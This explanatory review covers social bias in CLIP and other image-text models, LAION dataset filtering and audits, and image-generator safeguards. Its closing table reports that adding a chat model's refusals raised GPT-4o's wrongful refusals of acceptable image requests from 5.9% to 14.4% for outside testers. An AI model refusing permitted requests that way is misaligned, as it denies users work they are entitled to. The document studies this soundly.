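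The standard here is the make-up of the collection, not that of the real workforce.

CLIP's accuracy can also differ between groups of people. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) tested CLIP on matching web pictures with their captions and found it consistently better with pictures of men than of women. It did worst on adults and young people, even though they were the most common age groups in the test.

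In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested recognition of everyday objects, covering 408 concepts, in 25,215 photographs showing either men or women. CLIP recognised a necktie better in pictures of men, for instance. Many other concepts also had gaps, but some favoured men and some favoured women, so they largely offset each other and the averages for the two sexes were close.

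The necktie gap arose partly because the annotators had also labeled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties. A model that had learned the ordinary meaning of the word would miss those. Hall and colleagues point out that objects may also be more or less prominent depending on who is in the picture. A gap in accuracy can therefore come from the test's labels or the composition of the photographs, as well as from the model.

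CLIP was less accurate for blind users because of both the objects they photographed and how the pictures were taken. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024) tested 25 versions of CLIP in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. Average accuracy was 66.5% on web pictures and 51.5% on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people, and the gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 percentage points across versions. Poor lighting and partly hidden objects lowered accuracy, and CLIP recognised objects less well when they were described by material than by colour.

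Some of the gap between the collections could arise because they contain different objects, so Massiceti and colleagues also compared objects within a single collection made by blind users. CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects and 41.8% of those that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices, when the object was alone in the picture, and 50.9% and 25.8% in cluttered scenes. Training captions rarely mention such aids, and larger training sets raised accuracy for both kinds of object without narrowing the difference. Five example pictures of each object helped far more, raising accuracy to 88.3% for ordinary objects and 86.2% for assistive ones when the object was alone, though a gap of almost 15 points remained in cluttered scenes.

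### Whether bias carries over

Developers often build CLIP into other systems, so bias in its embeddings matters more if the finished product inherits it. Two studies from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied searches that use the embeddings unchanged. For each portrait, they computed an effect size comparing its association with pleasant and unpleasant words. They then retrieved the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words, each placed in a neutral sentence, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those 500 words were. If the faces more strongly associated with unpleasant words also retrieved the most unpleasant words, the association had carried over into the search. Other experiments reversed the direction of the search or retrieved pictures.

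The average rank correlation was 0.83 across 114 analyses, which covered three models and six groups defined by race and gender. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Forty-two of the analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieved pleasant words. The four experiments on bias each averaged between 0.78 and 0.91.

High correlations are to be expected, since the effect size and the search results come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues respond that the link was far from automatic, because in one experiment with BLIP-2 the correlation ranged from 0.51 for Asian men to 0.86 for White women. They also report that associations carry over more strongly into search results in larger models, but the evidence comes mainly from two sizes of CLIP. In one test involving White women, the correlation was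 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger. A higher correlation means that search results match the model's associations more closely, which can happen without the associations being worse.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared 29 versions of CLIP and first tested whether a model's bias was consistent across different kinds of pictures. They sorted the test pictures into clusters, such as sports, music and guitars, and measured bias in each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. The ranking of models clearly resembled the overall ranking only for watermarked pictures.

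They then took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to a language model through a small network. They trained only this network, leaving CLIP and the language model unchanged, so that the combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Of 28 correlations between bias in the original CLIP and bias in the combined system, the strongest was 0.61 and none was statistically significant.

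Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the systems becoming more alike during training, as each connection learns to translate CLIP's output into a form that the same language model can use. The average similarity in how two models arrange the same pictures rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it.

The study could easily have missed a moderate link, because with only ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test. All 29 models were also trained on subsets of LAION. If training data is the best predictor of bias, as the comparison of 131 models found, a set of models with such similar data leaves out much of the variation in bias that might have carried over.

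The two results are compatible because Ghate and colleagues compared pictures within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared different models. If ten versions of CLIP had accuracy gaps between men and women of 5 to 15 points, and the captioning systems built on them all had gaps of about 10, the two sets of gaps could be uncorrelated even though every system was biased. The choice of CLIP matters less when the captioning systems converge, but they may converge on a biased result.

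The amount of further training matters too. When a search engine ranks pictures by CLIP's own similarities, the learned associations directly affect the results, so tests of the embeddings are informative about it. The same is true of plain-language searches of security footage that use CLIP unchanged. In a captioning system, the added network and the language model also affect the output, so a developer has to test the finished system on the kinds of pictures it will receive.

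Systems that use CLIP to locate objects are more like the search engine. Hall and colleagues found that two of them, Detic and LSeg, had gender gaps in the same direction as CLIP's for many objects. Massiceti and colleagues gave examples in which two other such systems, as well as DALL-E 2, shared CLIP's weakness with blind users' data. Neither of the 2025 studies tested image generators.

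## Web-scraped training data and the effect of scale

Training data is the strongest known predictor of bias in CLIP models, but outsiders can't inspect the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP because OpenAI released the model without the data. LAION, a non-profit research group, built public datasets as a substitute. Stable Diffusion and many open versions of CLIP were trained on these datasets, which let researchers examine the kind of material such models learn from.

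### From web pages to training pairs

LAION began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved since 2008. Many images on those pages have alt-text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users and that search engines use for indexing. Alt-text could serve as a ready-made caption, but much of it is missing, stuffed with search keywords or useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text.

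To build the dataset described in *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) collected the address and alt-text of each image, downloaded the image, and dropped duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of each image and its text, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at samples. About 413 million pairs remained.

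*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) followed a year later. The group filtered 50 billion images with a lower threshold, 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, which removed about 90% of them. Of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion were in English, 2.26 billion were in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clear language, such as product names.

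LAION-400M worked as a substitute for OpenAI's data. A small CLIP model trained on it classified 62.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, including a subset that a CLIP-based program had selected as attractive. CLIP therefore influenced Stable Diffusion through both the text encoder and the choice of training pictures.

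LAION published links and captions, leaving users to download the images. It kept offensive but legal pictures and tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that filtering with CLIP would introduce CLIP's flaws into the dataset, and they strongly advised using the data only for academic research.

### Effects of filtering with CLIP

The filter was meant to remove captions unrelated to their images. But it used CLIP to score how well they matched, so captions that fit CLIP's learned associations were more likely to be kept.

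*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) used a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins to show that filtering by CLIP similarity can keep a false caption and reject a true one. CLIP gave the picture a similarity of 0.28 with a caption that called her an astronaut and 0.31 with one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Both captions mentioned the American flag. A threshold of 0.3 would keep only the false caption. An official portrait of Barack Obama also passed when paired with a conspiracy theory about his birthplace but failed with a plain description.

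The captions for Collins differ in more than her job, however. The higher-scoring one also correctly describes her as smiling in an orange jumpsuit, which could account for some of the extra 0.03. The examples show that such errors are easy to produce, but not how common they are.

Hong and colleagues measured the filter's effect on a whole collection by comparing 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a similar collection of web images, with the 30% that CLIP scored highest. In a sample of 100,000, Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering there were 42.1% more male faces than female ones, and afterwards 63.9% more, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%. The filter removed older women more often than older men, but among people under 20 it kept girls more often than boys.

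Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with other identity terms. Captions in most other languages passed less often than those in English. The filter kept 48% of English captions, compared with 30% of all image-text pairs. Pictures from American and British news sites passed more often than those from news sites elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues sorted faces into racial groups by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of portraits of people who had stated their own race. Faces in the Black group passed the filter most often and those in the Asian group least often, with the White group second lowest, so the filter did not consistently favor White faces over minority faces. White faces made up about two-thirds of the sample before filtering and a majority afterwards, which means the imbalance in this case came mainly from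 the web.

The filter also passed captions containing "career" or "technology" more often if they mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" more often if they mentioned a woman. The filtered training data therefore has a larger share of image-text pairs that fit gender stereotypes than the raw web data.

Hong and colleagues measured differences in outcome and do not claim that CLIP rejected a picture because of who was in it. Pictures of one group might come from websites with worse alt-text. The language result may also overstate the loss in LAION-5B, because they used an English-trained CLIP for every caption, while LAION used a multilingual version and a lower threshold for other languages.

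Filters for other kinds of web data have had similar effects. Hong and colleagues cite a study that found the quality filter for GPT-3's training text favoured writing from larger schools in wealthier, more urban areas. Another study found that a blocklist, which removes any page containing certain words, disproportionately removed mentions of marginalised groups. Al Sahili and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pouget and others that traced cultural and socioeconomic blind spots in image-text models to keeping only English captions.

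### Pornography and hate speech

LAION released LAION-400M with a public search page. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched it for ordinary words such as "aunty", "Latina" and "Nigerian", and got pornography, including scenes of rape.

The search page used CLIP to rank its results, so the fault might have been in CLIP rather than the collection. To check, Birhane and colleagues searched the captions directly. Of 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28.2% had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or the web address. The figure was 34.1% for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, and 16.4% for "nun". LAION's own tags missed most of these pairs. Of the 11,782 suspect pairs for "desi", only 164 were tagged as unsafe and 2,291 as uncertain.

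Those percentages are probably too high. The list of sexual words included "hot", which a plain text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel", so some of the disagreement with LAION's tags must come from harmless pictures matched by mistake. But the search page's results can be interpreted without a word list, and they showed that the collection held a good deal of violent pornography.

Birhane and other researchers then examined whether LAION-5B was cleaner than the smaller LAION-400M. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and used a program to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive. The "hate content rate" is the share of captions whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A follow-up, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), reports that LAION-5B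 had the higher rate at every threshold.

The follow-up offers two possible reasons. LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl to reach its target of 5 billion pairs, and it had lowered the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. Neither reason concerns size itself, so a group that collected five times as many pages of the same quality, with the same filter, should get the same rate of hate speech.

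### Two hundred million labelled people

The early audits relied on captions and small samples. In 2025 Leander Girrbach and colleagues published *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which labelled the people in all of the collection that was still available. Nearly a tenth of the links had stopped working by September 2022, leaving about 376 million image-text pairs.

An object-detection program drew a box around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. They had three AI models label a sample of boxes for perceived gender, and trained a classifier on the boxes where the models agreed. The classifier could also label a box "unclear", or "mixed" if it held several people. A second classifier, built in much the same way, assigned one of seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity.

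Two people checked the results by labelling 648 of the images by hand. They never labelled an image female when the classifier had labelled it male, or the reverse, though they sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier's label was based on clothing. Race was much harder to label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.638 between the classifier and the human annotators, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier is about as reliable on race as another person would be, and people often differ about the race of a stranger in a photograph, especially when choosing between White, Latino and Middle Eastern.

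About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes. The White category accounted for about 28% of all boxes, four times as many as the next largest category, Black.

Girrbach and colleagues then collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole collection. The table gives the relative change in each group's share.

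| Perceived group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A rise of 206% means the share roughly triples. If Middle Eastern people made up 2% of the collection, for example, they would make up about 6% of the pictures with crime-related captions.

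When a caption mentions a crime, the person in the picture may be a detective, a victim or an actor rather than the accused. The counts don't separate these cases. The distinction may matter little in training a model like CLIP, though, since every such image-caption pair links the face with the word.

Captions of men were also more often negative in tone than captions of women (33% versus 21%, excluding neutral captions). The negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

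Girrbach and colleagues write that their counts confirm OpenAI's original test of CLIP. The counts match that test for men but not for race, since OpenAI's CLIP gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's model learned from different data and had to choose from a peculiar list of labels. Still, the difference shows that it is risky to infer a model's behaviour directly from a dataset's statistics.

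### From captions to models

With so many labelled pictures, the researchers could test how closely models follow their data. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and computed the share that showed women. They compared this share with the word's gender association in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, measured by the effect size used in earlier studies.

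If the model's bias were exactly proportional to the bias in its training data, plotting one against the other would put all the words on a straight line. A straight line fit fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation between words (R² = 0.71) when the researchers measured the model's associations on pictures from LAION itself, 64% on another set of photographs, and 57% on artificial faces. More flexible curves improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

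The researchers also generated pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion and counted the women. The fit was almost the same, with an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The paper therefore concludes that simple counts of how often each word appears with each gender predict 60 to 70% of gender bias in these models.

That is strong evidence that data matters, but it doesn't mean that LAION caused 60 to 70% of the bias. The counts predicted Stable Diffusion's output well even though it learned from parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on other data. This is presumably because large web collections resemble one another. A firmer test would be to change the captions, train a new model and see whether its bias changed as predicted, which would be expensive at this scale.

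Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links. If "toolbox" often appears in captions with "mechanic", and "mechanic" with men, a model may associate toolboxes with men even if few pictures show men with toolboxes. The straight-line method doesn't account for these indirect links or for any amplification by the model.

The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who were not white. So the data links Middle Eastern people with crime, but the study doesn't establish how much of that link ends up in a model.

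### Links to child abuse images

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. Thiel found many hundreds of known images, along with new ones that outside organisations later verified.

Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory did not look at the pictures. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images, and software can compare these with the hash of any other image. PhotoDNA, the main tool in the study, can recognise a picture even after someone has resized or slightly altered it. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images with embeddings close to those of confirmed matches. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, some of the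 material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The researchers reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the pictures could be taken down.

LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) puts the number of live links in the Stanford report at 1,008, or 0.000017% of the collection. LAION also complains that it heard of the findings from a journalist the day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

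The filters that LAION had used against illegal material relied on CLIP embeddings. To repair the dataset, it instead used lists of hashes, with 16.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and about 3,000 from Thiel. LAION had already computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 so that users could detect tampering. It could therefore compare the two sets of hashes without opening any links, and it removed 2,236 links.

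LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. In another respect the count could be too low, because the hashes that LAION matched change completely if anyone resizes or re-saves a file. The method therefore finds only exact copies of images already on a list, and the dataset could still contain abuse images that no organisation had catalogued and altered copies of known ones.

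Partly for this reason, LAION went further when it released the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. One version leaves out 65 million pairs that had a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version leaves out 176 million and removes most pornography. LAION also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children. It concluded that automatic filters alone can't keep abuse images out of a web collection, and urged other developers to obtain hash lists too.

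Researchers have since returned to the collection. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, draws a new training set from Re-LAION-5B.

The repair did not change models already trained on the original LAION dataset, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The effect of a thousand pictures among billions on those models is unknown. LAION may not have been the only dataset with this problem. CommonPool's makers had used a text filter to remove sexual content, but Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample of about 400,000 image-text pairs, and a few of the captions contained words such as "schoolgirl". They did not open those pictures. Commercial developers' private datasets come from the same web, and outsiders cannot search them.

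### More data

The argument for gathering billions of image-text pairs with little checking is that enough correct captions will outweigh the wrong ones, or, as Birhane and colleagues put it in 2021, that "scale beats noise". This seems to be true for ordinary recognition. When LAION used the same amount of computation to train a large CLIP model on either 400 million or 2 billion pairs, accuracy on ImageNet was 73.9% with the smaller collection and 75.4% with the larger.

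More data averages out random errors, such as captions that mix up cats and dogs, but not stereotypes. If web captions consistently pair one group with crime, a larger sample of the same web contains the same pairing, and the model only learns it more precisely. By this reasoning, more data should leave bias roughly unchanged.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues found a less clear pattern when they compared models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on the 2 billion English pairs of LAION-5B. They tested the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had agreed to take part, stated their own race and gender, and posed in identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, a model had to choose either "human being" or one of the seven insulting labels from OpenAI's test. The table gives the share of each group that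 two of the models labelled "criminal".

| Group | Small model, 400 million pairs | Small model, 2 billion | Large model, 400 million | Large model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Black women | 81% | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| Latina women | 16% | 1% | 4% | 39% |
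| White women | 9% | 1% | 2% | 23% |
| Asian women | 11% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In the large model (428 million parameters), the extra data raised the rate by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the small model (151 million), it lowered the rate for every group. In a third model, also small, the rate fell for every group except White women.

The paper bases its warning about scale on the large model, where the "criminal" label became more common with more training data. Over the same change, "suspicious person" fell by about 65 percentage points for Black men and 75 for Latino men. The model trained on less data had already given most of these men an insulting label, and their chance of being labeled "human being" hardly changed. The clearest deterioration was for women, whose chance of being labeled "human being" fell by about 56 points if they were White and 41 if they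 were Latina. For Asian men, that chance rose by 50 points.

The rate for White men also rose steeply, from 8% to 61%, so Black men were about 1.5 times as likely as White men to be labelled criminals before the increase in data and about 1.3 times as likely after it. The bias against Black men relative to White men, as measured by skew, fell while the harm rate rose sharply.

Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse the results. Few people would write "a human being" under a photograph, so the harmless label was a weak match from the start. The portraits may have made this worse, because a person with a blank expression in front of a plain background looks like a police photograph, and a model that had learned to recognise that style might choose "criminal" for this reason. They don't test that explanation, but they do mention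 that the models also differed in training details such as batch size and the number of passes through the data.

On other pictures, the same increase in data had a much smaller effect. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the small and large LAION models on FairFace and on PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in settings such as offices and sports grounds. The numbers below come from their main results table. A skew of 1 means one group got a crime label twice as often as another, and the figure for race is an average over all pairs of groups.

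| Test pictures and model | Gender skew, 400 million → 2 billion pairs | Race skew | Share labelled criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, small | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
| FairFace, large | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| PATA, small | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |
| PATA, large | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |

Both kinds of skew rose in three out of four cases, although the models wrongly applied crime labels about as often as before. Because these labels are so rare, a handful of portraits can change the skew considerably.

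Al Sahili and colleagues' table suggests that going from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs of LAION data did not reduce bias overall, and sometimes increased it. Of the table's 24 skew figures, which also cover labels for coldness and for a lack of drive, 14 rose and 10 fell. This doesn't support their statement that every measure of bias got worse with more data.

The source of the data made at least as much difference as the amount. When trained on 400 million pairs, the large model had a gender skew for crime labels on FairFace of 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION's. Its race skew was 5.28 with OpenAI's data and 2.76 with LAION's. Across both model sizes and both image sets, OpenAI's data gave the lower gender skew in three of four cases and the higher race skew in three of four, so a developer who switched datasets would mostly reduce one bias and increase the other.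 The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses these findings.

### Larger models and curated data

The widest comparison is more favourable to data. Sarridis and colleagues, whose 194 models did poorly on blond men, examined which model features were associated with better accuracy on each model's worst-performing group. They used the hair-colour task, where gender is the misleading cue, and UrbanCars, where models classify a car as a city or country type. In UrbanCars pictures, the background and a nearby object may both suggest the wrong answer, such as when a pickup truck is pasted into a street next to a traffic light.

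| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on ordinary pictures but not on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons of models that differed only in size, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the surroundings fit the object but misleads when they don't. The benefit of more training data carried over to UrbanCars much better than the benefit of larger models.

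This result and the LAION studies appear to conflict because their tests measure different things. Hair colour and car type are visible in the picture, so a model that sees more examples can learn to ignore misleading cues. No visible feature makes someone a criminal, so a model that has to choose between "criminal" and "suspicious person" can only rely on associations with such faces in its training captions, and more captions may strengthen those associations. UrbanCars also doesn't test for social bias.

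The 194 models were trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and much of the correlation could come from the poor results of models trained on the smallest datasets. There was no clear trend between LAION-400M and LAION's 2 billion English pairs, as average accuracy for the worst group rose from 60.3% to 62.2% on UrbanCars but fell from 79.0% to 76.0% on hair colour.

Sarridis and colleagues put more hope in curation, the careful selection of training pairs. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% for the worst group in UrbanCars, which tests car recognition. Those trained on a Common Crawl collection of similar size, which the paper classes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. On hair colour, the only one of the two tests that includes people, the averages were nearly the same, at 78.0% for DFNDR-2B and 77.7% for the Common Crawl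 collection.

The averages also mix models of different designs, so some of the difference may not be due to the data. "Curated" here means selected for accuracy. The CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues examined was also a form of curation. Its users adopted it because it improved ImageNet scores, but it reduced the share of women and of non-English captions.

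## Safeguards in image generators since DALL-E 2

Before training its 2022 image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the data, and the resulting model generated fewer images of women.

### A limited release

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April 2022, after outside experts had looked for faults in it. By 18 May the users had made more than 3 million images, and the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). A wider beta release followed in July. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the system blocked text prompts and uploaded pictures that its filters flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and the company used both software and staff to monitor for misuse.

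OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, its earlier text model, which it let vetted companies use commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, the OpenAI policy researcher who led *Evaluating CLIP*, conceded to a journalist that this might have to change, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's staged release of DALL-E 2 could not restrain other developers. The same article quotes the model's risks document, in which OpenAI admitted that even a harmless preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology.

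### Filtering the training pictures

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company built classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content in these images. Staff first wrote a description of each category and collected a few hundred examples that fit it and a few hundred that did not.

People then labelled more pictures to correct the classifiers' mistakes. Some were pictures that a classifier had flagged. Most of these were harmless, and labelling them trained the classifier to raise fewer false alarms. To find pictures that the classifier had wrongly let through, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual pictures they tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones.

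OpenAI set the final filter threshold to let through as few rule-breaking pictures as possible, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on new material later but can't easily remove what the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model showed more men than women, and the filtered model showed almost only men.

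OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering removed more pictures of women than of men. Web pictures may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, so even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, wrongly flagging harmless pictures of women.

To measure the change, the company counted selected words in the captions before filtering, after filtering, and after applying a correction called reweighting.

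| Word in caption | Change after filtering | Change after filtering and reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | −14% | −1% |
| "man" | −6% | +1% |

OpenAI's post swaps the two words when it gives the corrected figures, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the right order.

The loss of captions alone looks too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If a collection started with 100 captions for each word, 86 for "woman" and 94 for "man" would remain, so the share for "woman" would fall only from 50% to about 48%. Perhaps the filters removed more women from business pictures than from others, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI published no counts of the pictures it generated, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

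### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some of the pictures left after filtering count for more during training. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a collection with equal numbers of each, so cats make up two-thirds of what is left. Multiplying the loss for every dog picture by two restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each dog picture twice.

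Nobody can list every feature that a filter has disturbed, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, drawing equally from both. Each remaining picture x received the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one. A dog picture therefore comes from the unfiltered collection with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture then counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the equal shares of the unfiltered collection.

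OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple by building it on a small CLIP model. A very accurate classifier could have learned the filter's exact rule, identified every remaining picture as having passed the filter, and given them all the same weight, which would have corrected nothing. A cruder classifier detects only broad changes, such as pictures of women becoming scarcer.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. But reweighting was meant only to undo the bias added by the filter. The unfiltered model already showed more men than women as chief executives, and OpenAI left that bias for later work.

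OpenAI also loosened its training-data filters for DALL-E 3, released in 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against showing women. Looser filters also let in more sexual material, so OpenAI has to rely more on checks of prompts and finished pictures.

### Duplicates and copied pictures

OpenAI also wanted to stop its models from reproducing training images, which might include photographs of private people. It generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and compared each with the caption's original image. A few hundred were true copies. Almost all of these were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times.

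Repetition encourages copying because every near-duplicate adds to the training loss. Storing the details of a drawing that appears once lowers the loss only a little, but storing those of a drawing that appears a hundred times lowers it roughly a hundred times as much. A simple drawing also takes little capacity to store.

OpenAI searched for duplicates by sorting the images into clusters of similar ones and comparing only those within the same cluster, because comparing every possible pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a small sample, one round of clustering found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and five different rounds together found 97%. Removing duplicates cut the collection by almost a quarter. OpenAI then repeated the test with a model trained on the remaining images and found no copied images. Human judges slightly preferred this model's pictures.

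Removing near-duplicates from training data can also increase bias. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) studied image-text models trained on LAION-400M after a program had removed half the data as near-duplicates. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full-data model's, but in some cases the gap between how well the models recognised men and women grew. A version of the method that accounts for demographic groups reduced this added bias.

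### Stable Diffusion and open weights

In August 2022, a month after DALL-E 2's beta began, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The release included a licence that prohibited various harmful uses and a program that checked finished pictures for sexual content.

OpenAI's filters are hard to avoid because DALL-E 2 runs on the company's own computers, where every request has to pass through the filters. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was a separate program from the model's weights, so people who run the model at home can run it without the checker. No staff can see their requests or suspend their accounts, and a licence is hard to enforce against users whom nobody can identify.

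A developer that releases a model's weights openly can still decide beforehand what the model learns. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed every training picture that an automatic classifier rated more than 10% likely to be pornographic. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. In December, the company raised the threshold to 98% for the last part of version 2.1's training.

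Stricter filtering makes unwanted pictures harder to produce, but it gives less protection when users have the model's weights. They can train the model further on pictures of their choice, so OpenAI's remark that a developer can always teach a model more later also applies to them. People who have already downloaded an old version can also keep using it after a new one is released.

Schuhmann and colleagues argued for openness in the LAION-5B paper, saying that private datasets and models had concentrated research in a few industrial laboratories, making it less transparent and slowing progress. Thiel's later discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B supports the point about transparency, because the discovery depended on public data.

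That is a stronger argument for publishing data than for publishing weights, because researchers can test a generator through a company's website without the weights. The company can, however, change the model, limit the number of tests or refuse access. Giving the weights only to approved researchers would reduce misuse, but someone would have to choose them, and a company has an interest in choosing friendly ones.

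### Layers of checks

Commercial generators now combine several safeguards. In GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI released in March 2025, the chat model could refuse a request before image generation began. Classifiers then checked the prompt and any uploaded pictures. More classifiers and a model trained to reason about the content policy checked the generated image before the user saw it.

OpenAI measured how often this system produced a picture that broke the rules and how often it refused a request it should have accepted. The company ran each test with only the prompt and picture filters, and again with the chat model's refusals added.

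| Source of prompts | Unsafe pictures, filters only → with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated testing | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

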